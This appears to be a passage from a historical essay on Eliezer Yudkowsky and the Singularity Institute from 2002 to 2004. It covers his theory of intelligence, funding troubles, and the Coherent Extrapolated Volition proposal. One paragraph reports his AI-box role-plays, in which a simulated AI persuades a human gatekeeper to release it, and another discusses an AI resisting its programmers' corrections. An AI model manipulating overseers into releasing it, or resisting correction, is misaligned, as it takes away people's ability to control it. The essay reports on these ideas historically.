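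He described four stages in the division of work between an AI and its programmers. In the first, the AI can do no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without redesigning them. In the second, it improves a few of its own parts. In the third, it does a significant share of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives progress. In the fourth, it makes the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but not as well.

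Yudkowsky said the list ends there because the field treated what came next as taboo, but he discussed it anyway. He argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if AI stopped improving at exactly the level of the first species able to study its own intelligence. To illustrate how quickly hardware could grow, he used the roughly sixfold increase in the size of the human prefrontal cortex, relative to that of other primates, over five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 1.5 × log₂6, or about 3.9 years.

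This is a good reason not to treat human intelligence as a natural limit, but much weaker evidence about how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, and said he had "no idea" where self-sustaining improvement would begin or how fast it would then go. The value of r, the size of each gain relative to the one before, was as uncertain as it had been in 2000.

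### What was missing, and what was built instead

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his account was descriptive rather than constructive. Its largest gap was at the level of concepts. He needed a way to store a concept so that an AI could recognise examples of it, impose it on a mental image, and learn it from experience without using an impossible amount of computing power. He thought solving all three problems together would be much harder than solving each separately.

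His only detailed solution was for a concept like "red". The AI would find that the colours of the right answers clustered together, then store the cluster's centre and spread. It could recognise a red ball by checking whether its colour was near the centre, and imagine one by loading the central colour into the image. But the method handles one feature at a time, so it can't detect a relationship between two features. For "five", he described the steps in learning the concept but gave no program that could carry them out.

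Yudkowsky also assumed that a mind can run its perception in reverse to produce mental images. He pointed to nerve connections in the brain that might do this, but noted that neuroscientists had not established that they did. He cited many experiments on human and animal minds to support particular points, but he had not tested his theory as a whole in any working AI.

The AI that companies later built did not follow Yudkowsky's design. The capable systems of 2026 come from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and nobody programs a separate level for concepts or thoughts. In 2002 he counted neural networks among the general-purpose tools that might help early in a project but could not replace the rest of a mind. He also thought an AI might not need to understand human language until late in its development, whereas today's leading models learn from text from the beginning.

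He was right that an AI would have to learn most of its concepts rather than have programmers type them in by hand. But this doesn't show that a mind needs his five levels, since neural networks learn concepts without anyone designing those levels into them.

His stages of self-improvement have lasted better, because they don't depend on how the AI works. Companies now try to measure something similar. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. This is roughly Yudkowsky's third stage, reached with a very different kind of AI.

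### Who paid for the research

At the end of the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he intended to build a mind as soon as the institute had the funding. Seven months later, he was trying to raise money for his own salary.

On 7 November 2002, Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine Atkins could no longer support the institute financially because of a long series of personal money problems. They would stay on the board, and he stressed that they still believed in its work. Yudkowsky wrote in his appeal, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002), that his fellowship had paid $24,000 a year and that the Atkinses had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. He now needed about $32,000 a year to keep the same standard of living. He could survive on $24,000, but would probably have to stop going to conferences.

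An earlier major donor had given enough for another four months, to the end of February 2003. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, and then look for a job that left him some energy for research. He said he would consider taking a job a failure because, in his view, nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

The institute had other donations, and Atkins said the change would not affect them. But Yudkowsky was a director as well as an employee, and the institute had made a rule that it could pay him only from gifts that donors had specifically released for his fellowship. The rule was a sensible protection for other donors, but it left his job dependent on very few people. He had little hope of getting money from large foundations, which he thought had narrow interests, took many months to decide, and relied on committees whose members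 were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought individuals were the most likely source.

*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), posted on the website LessWrong, reviews the institute's tax returns and describes some of its later finances. The institute paid Yudkowsky research grants in 2002, 2003 and 2004, so he evidently found new support. According to the returns, no public funds went towards the grants. The institute took in more than it spent in each of those years, and at the end of 2004 it had about $32,450, roughly what Yudkowsky had thought one year of his fellowship should cost.

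The review has no figures for 2000 or 2001, though MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a return for each year. The appeal and the review show that the institute was small, but not how much it raised and spent in total before 2002. A few months before the appeal, it was relying partly on unpaid help. Timelines records that it appointed a volunteer coordinator, Christian Rovner, in September 2002 and opened a mailing list for volunteers a month later.

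### Finney's advice

Hal Finney, a cryptographer, replied to the appeal the same day. He suggested that Yudkowsky list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with his earlier goals, and set goals for the next 12 to 24 months, since any donor would want to know. He also advised him to get a degree. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had needed one to be taken seriously, and Finney thought that credentials often counted for more than good ideas. He realised that Yudkowsky might see a degree as a detour if he still expected the Singularity in 2008, but said that date had "never seemed credible" to him.

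Yudkowsky answered in *The nature of academia* (2002) that Drexler's experience was one of the main reasons not to get a degree. Drexler had earned his doctorate and done the calculations, but critics such as the chemist Richard Smalley dismissed him without giving any numbers. Yudkowsky expected AI researchers to be even harder to persuade, because their field had so little evidence to settle its arguments. He thought only a working AI would convince them. If a doctorate turned out to be useful, he wrote, the institute could recruit somebody who had one.

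He defended the 2008 date less directly. He imagined that in 2008 it suddenly seemed likely that enormous computing power would be available by 2010, and that the world urgently needed a complete theory of Friendly AI and preferably a tested prototype. He asked whether he could then get back the six years he would have spent on a degree.

This is an argument for preparing early even if the Singularity was unlikely to happen in 2008. Finney was right about the date. Yudkowsky had a fair point that a doctorate would not prove his theory, but he did not respond to the suggestion that he list his accomplishments and goals. Writing the list would have taken an afternoon, compared with six years for a doctorate, and the suggestion was the advice most relevant to a donor deciding whether to pay him.

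### Why building had to wait

In these years Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligence would discover the right morality and follow it, and he came to believe that nobody should build one until the theory of Friendly AI was ready. He described the change in two 2008 essays, "My Naturalistic Awakening" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Timelines dates the awakening to between 2000 and 2003. In the second essay he wrote that he had known so little that only refusing to go ahead until he was sure the ground was safe could have saved him.

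The word "awakening" suggests a single moment, but his writing at the time points to a slower change, with the two beliefs shifting separately.

Yudkowsky gave up the belief about morality first. It was already weakening in the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, and *Creating Friendly AI* gave him a strong reason to drop it. He argued there that an AI won't develop an urge to retaliate by accident. He used the argument mainly to reassure people, but it also implies that an AI won't develop a conscience by accident. In *Levels of Organization*, he included reciprocal altruism, anger at people who harm the community, and even the ways humans argue about morality among the products of evolution.

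He also described a possible superintelligence with no morality that humans would recognise. Evolution had produced intelligent beings without any understanding, so a program might conceivably improve itself without understanding how. Yudkowsky called this "disturbing", because he could not think of a way to make such a system share human moral concerns. By April 2002, he no longer thought that greater intelligence guaranteed good behaviour. Confinement was not an obvious answer either. In two role-plays in March and July 2002, he played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and according to Timelines, it got out both times.

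Yet in the same paper Yudkowsky was ready to start building as soon as he had funding. He thought civilisation would soon need more than human intelligence to survive. He argued that an AI's morality should be designed along with its intelligence, but left the design of morality out of the paper for lack of space. In the November appeal, he put more emphasis on theory, listing "as much specific Friendly AI theory as possible in advance" among the institute's first tasks. In his reply to Finney, he called for a complete theory, but also presented a working AI as the only way to win the scientific argument. Neither email made finishing the theory a condition for starting to build.

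The case for waiting follows from a weakness in Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which relied on the AI to help correct its programmers' mistakes. The part of the AI that does the correcting has to work first, because if the programmers get it wrong, the AI may have no reason to accept their attempts to fix it. When Yudkowsky answered Bill Hibbard in May 2003, he still had no finished theory of how to build that part correctly.

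The main objection, which Yudkowsky had partly made himself, is that if only a working AI can show whether a theory of intelligence is right, researchers who refuse to build anything may never find out what is wrong with their theory. Small experiments might avoid this problem, but only if they are safe and their lessons still apply to a much more capable system. Yudkowsky expected intelligence to rise very rapidly, so he doubted that researchers could safely learn by trial and error.

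The shortage of money makes his second change of mind harder to date. In early 2003 the institute had neither the funds nor the programmers for a serious attempt at AI, so it lost very little by waiting. The fact that it built nothing that year is therefore weak evidence that it had already decided to put theory first.

On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky posted an update on the institute to the SL4 mailing list. According to Timelines, he discussed the need for an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality.

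## A new director and Coherent Extrapolated Volition, 2004

The institute found its executive director, Tyler Emerson, almost a year later. It announced his appointment on 4 March 2004, according to its May bulletin. The 2005 Wikipedia article gives the date as 11 March and describes him as the institute's second full-time employee. The bulletin's date is probably right, since Emerson sent out the bulletin himself less than three months after the announcement.

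Emerson had helped to organise the first Accelerating Change Conference, a meeting of futurists at Stanford University. His new job was to run the institute, raise money and build a larger community that could pay for Friendly AI. On 7 April the institute appointed Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for it for the previous two years, as part-time advocacy director. He was to represent it at conferences, find new supporters and explain its aims to the public.

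Emerson planned to send the new bulletin every other month. He used it to thank nine volunteers by name, including Christian Rovner, their coordinator since 2002. The volunteers met in an online chat room every Sunday evening. One of them, Michael Roy Ames, formed a Canadian branch that year so that Canadian donors could claim tax relief. In October the institute announced an advisory board, whose first members were the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute.

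The institute did all this on very little money. In March and April it received $7,000 from Edwin Evans, $1,200 from Mikko Rauhala and two one-time gifts of $200. Five monthly donors gave a combined $280 a month. If each of them paid twice, the institute received about $9,200 over the two months, three-quarters of it from Evans.

Emerson also hoped to raise $20,000 for what the bulletin called Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary". Larger donors would pledge $10,000 to match other people's gifts over 90 days. By May he had one pledge, for $2,000. The drive ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to the Wikipedia article. That was slightly more than the $32,000 a year Yudkowsky had asked for in 2002, and it is the best evidence that hiring a director helped.

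### A promise to wait

By May 2004, the institute had promised in the bulletin not to start any project with a major potential for existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival) until someone had proved that the result would be good overall for all of humanity. It considered its theory of intelligence nearly complete, but the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. Meanwhile, it was recruiting a team of programmers and had confirmed two members, including Yudkowsky.

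The same bulletin included an extract from the institute's FAQ on how to "accelerate the singularity". The institute recommended accelerating the development of AI, and doing so safely by making the AI Friendly.

These positions are compatible if the institute meant to hurry its own theoretical work and have a team ready to start as soon as it was safe. They are much harder to reconcile if it meant to hurry AI in general, because other researchers had not promised to wait, and Yudkowsky was arguing that same month that faster computers made it easier to wipe out humanity without helping to make AI Friendly. The extract did not make clear which the institute meant.

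The promise was also less definite than it sounds. In its appeal for Yudkowsky's salary, the institute required only that the theory be "sufficiently complete", a much lower standard than proof. It did not explain what would count as a proof or who would check it.

### 3 Laws Unsafe

Emerson's main publicity campaign that year took advantage of the film *I, Robot*, which opened on 16 July. The film drew on Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that obey three laws. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

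The institute's website "3 Laws Unsafe" offered articles, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list on why such rules would not make AI safe. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004) contrasted the film's "extremely dangerous" constraints with the institute's research into a mind "humane in nature".

The popular blog Boing Boing (2004) carried Emerson's notice on the day the film opened. So did the technology news site Slashdot, above Rob Carr's review of the film, *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*. The Slashdot page drew 639 comments. Many were about the film, but some discussed the institute's question. One reader doubted that programmers who could not yet prevent simple memory errors could make three such abstract rules foolproof. Others pointed out that Asimov had written his stories to show the laws going wrong. The institute knew this, and in May it had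 described the campaign as a continuation of Asimov's own work. It was arguing against people who took the laws seriously as engineering, and it still had to offer them a better alternative.

### What Fred wants

Yudkowsky had written his alternative, "Collective Volition", in May. In a notice for the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species agreed with it. The paper later became known as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, or CEV.

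In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. Programmers have to keep a goal intact while the AI rewrites itself, choose a good goal, and specify a goal so that the AI does not kill everyone in pursuing it. He thought the last was the hardest. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Coherent extrapolated volition was his answer to only the second problem, choosing a good goal.

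Yudkowsky began with the example of a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

To extrapolate someone's volition is to predict what they would choose under better conditions. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would want if:

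- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** Somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI does not count the murder as part of his volition.
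- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI predicts how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell.

Such predictions can go wrong in several ways, which Yudkowsky described with three provisional measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the volition is | You have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
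| Muddle | How far the volition contradicts itself | You want a banana only if you don't get one |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now | You would agree at once (short), after long study (medium), or would find it incomprehensible (long) |

"Coherence" is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It is not a simple majority. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but if, for example, the AI multiplied each group's size by the strength of its preference, a minority preference seven times as strong as the majority's would win by 70 to 60.

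He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

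### The initial dynamic

Yudkowsky called the procedure that extrapolates volitions a "dynamic". The programmers would write only the "initial dynamic", which would find out what humanity wanted to replace it with. The answer might be a better version of the same procedure, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers would not have to settle every moral question, but the initial dynamic would have to work well enough to find something better.

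This built on the external reference semantics of *Creating Friendly AI*, which also allowed for mistaken goals. In June 2004 Ames, the Canadian volunteer, suggested on SL4 that humanity's volition was simply data for the AI to use. Yudkowsky disagreed because he still worried, as he had in 2001, that an AI built to satisfy people might rewire them. He wanted the AI to treat its own decision-making as an approximation of what humanity would decide, but admitted he was not sure how to define this formally.

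### Why the AI would get no list of values

Yudkowsky objected to the Three Laws, and to any similar short list, because such a list leaves out most of what people care about. He imagined human psychology as a sum of 245 separate drives. Even if programmers copied ten of them into an AI perfectly, the AI would disregard the other 235, and it might protect people from harm by taking away their freedom.

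A list would also preserve the moral mistakes of the people who wrote it. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and Yudkowsky suggested that later generations might be as horrified by keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school as people now are by slavery. He wanted the AI to predict such changes of mind and act on them early.

Tarleton (2010) defended this approach to machine ethics in a paper with the same main title as Yudkowsky's, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He argued that programming one moral theory into an AI would raise many philosophical and practical difficulties, and that it would be better to build a system that discovers which goals people would want on reflection.

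Yudkowsky argued in the paper against starting with a direct vote, because people's decisions often conflict with their volitions, as Fred's did. He expected direct voting to take over gradually as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. In the later LessWrong discussion *Criticisms of CEV request for links*, one participant wished that the word "extrapolated" in the proposal's name were "expressed".

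### Removing the reason to fight

Yudkowsky also hoped that CEV would give people less reason to fight over who programs the AI. He imagined a team of al-Qaeda programmers, skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and afraid of making a mistake, who ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would fail, but they might persuade him to extrapolate the wishes of everyone on Earth. That would suit them because they expect people who know more to see the truth of Islam. The American expects people who know more to agree with him, so he can offer the programmers the same advice.

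The argument works only for people who suspect they may be wrong and are willing to let humanity decide. Yudkowsky called a programmer who wants to own the world "Dennis", and CEV gives Dennis no reason to cooperate. Even among the cautious projects, Yudkowsky did not know whether there would be anything left to fight over.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) argued that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* repeated the neglect of politics he had criticised in 2003. He doubted that the institute could build AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten to imprison staff who continued or publicised their work. He compared this with the treatment of George Davida, a computer scientist who had applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

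In the paper, Yudkowsky argued, much as he had in 2003, that it hardly matters who builds an AI without solving the technical problems. He added that well-meaning academics were far more likely than terrorists to build such an AI first. This does not answer Hibbard, because if the institute had solved the problems, its solution would have been worth seizing.

### Whether people would agree

Yudkowsky thought that arguing about what humanity would turn out to want was enjoyable and useless, so he required SL4 members to donate to the institute before doing it. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought a month, $200 bought a year, and $1,000 bought a pass that lasted until the Singularity. Members could still point out problems with the proposal for free.

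One such problem was that humanity might have no shared wishes. Yudkowsky expected much disagreement to disappear once people knew more, thought better and dropped impulses they disliked in themselves. He also repeated his earlier argument that hostile wishes cancel out while goodwill adds up, now citing Gandhi and Martin Luther King as examples of goodwill.

This gives some reason to expect agreement on a few basic matters. It gives much less reason to expect agreement on whole ways of life, because people can disagree without hatred or factual error. Hibbard argued that the AI could predict only a range of possible futures, and that there might be no single volition that held across all of them.

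Yudkowsky accepted that the wishes might not converge, and in that case he wanted the AI to stop rather than invent an answer. He would let the programmers try a small number of reasonable definitions of "want". He also thought the AI might need only enough agreement for "emergency first aid". It might be enough for the AI to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would support a measure.

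Goertzel later proposed Coherent Aggregated Volition, which would combine people's wishes with much less extrapolation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *A review of proposals toward safe AI* objected that it would leave people's wishes for the death of their enemies unchanged. Yudkowsky designed extrapolation to remove such wishes, as it removes Fred's wish to kill Steve in the paper's example. But Fred already believes that hatred is wrong, and someone who approves of hating an enemy might keep the wish. The paper doesn't describe extrapolation precisely enough to determine whether the wish would remain.

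### Whose wishes count

The AI would start from the wishes of everyone alive, about six billion people in 2004. Chimpanzees would have a say only if humanity's volition gave them one. Yudkowsky was unsure about infants and people with severe brain damage, because a literal extrapolation of an infant's mind might not lead to a human adult.

Samantha Atkins, an early reader, suggested that a rare individual or small group might have better goals than the majority. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need a standard of what is better, and could get one only from people. If the programmers decided who was wise, he argued, they would be taking over the world by proxy.

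Rovner worried about minorities. Yudkowsky agreed that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. Rovner asked why the AI should have such power over people who did not share the majority's views. Yudkowsky replied that he would not write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He also argued that a collective procedure could decide to give each person control over their own life, while separate individual procedures could never agree to change the rules that joined them.

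This is a reasonable argument for starting with a collective procedure, but it leaves out the possibility that the majority would make its own rule permanent. A minority that had lost its vote could not reopen the question either.

### If the result is abhorrent

Yudkowsky's main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Neither the judge nor the programmers could change the outcome. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he wrote. He had not decided whether the AI would need a Last Judge.

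If the judge refused, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts in total. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, compared with 4 bits for sixteen outcomes. He thought a team that needed more than three attempts was incompetent.

A judge might, however, reject moral progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have found the interracial marriages of 2000 disgusting. A judge from 2004 might be just as wrong about a better future, and could not tell from revulsion alone whether the AI or the judge had made a mistake.

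He also wrote that refusing would leave humanity no worse off than before. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that careless researchers would otherwise build an AI that killed everyone. Hibbard similarly pointed out that an AI that shuts itself down because people's wishes do not converge does nothing to stop other groups from building theirs.

### Whether anyone could compute it

Rovner asked how the AI would carry out the extrapolation. Yudkowsky described an ideal that the AI would approximate, in which it gave a person new knowledge, let them think for a year, and watched how their opinions changed over fifty years of growing up. The AI would need to model each mind and how billions of people influence one another. He thought ordinary programming was hopelessly inadequate for this, so a very capable AI would have to do it.

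Hibbard repeated his 2003 objection that the AI would need other values while it was still learning. He also complained that Yudkowsky imagined other people's AIs mistaking smiley faces for happy humans, yet trusted his own to recognise human screams. But an AI could tell smiley faces from happy humans and still make smiley faces, if its programmers had defined its goal by pictures of smiles. The objection about learning is more serious, because the AI has to be safe before it can work out what humanity wants.

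A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, with experiences of its own. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could predict the wishes of a whole population without modelling individuals so closely. He worried that this restriction might distort its predictions, and asked readers to raise the problem again in a year.

In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) called all such ideas "highly science-fictional". He thought extrapolating humanity's volition would be harder than building a superhuman AI, so the AI would probably come first. His alternative would involve living people in each round of the process, which would let them object but also bring back some of the ignorance and hostility that extrapolation is supposed to remove.

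Within two days of writing the CEV essay, Yudkowsky noticed that he had been confusing two tasks, designing the initial dynamic and describing a good world to live in. He decided that his rules on coherence and influence belonged mainly to the second, because requiring compromise at every step might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He kept the initial dynamic, but added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, which is a broader claim than he made at the time.
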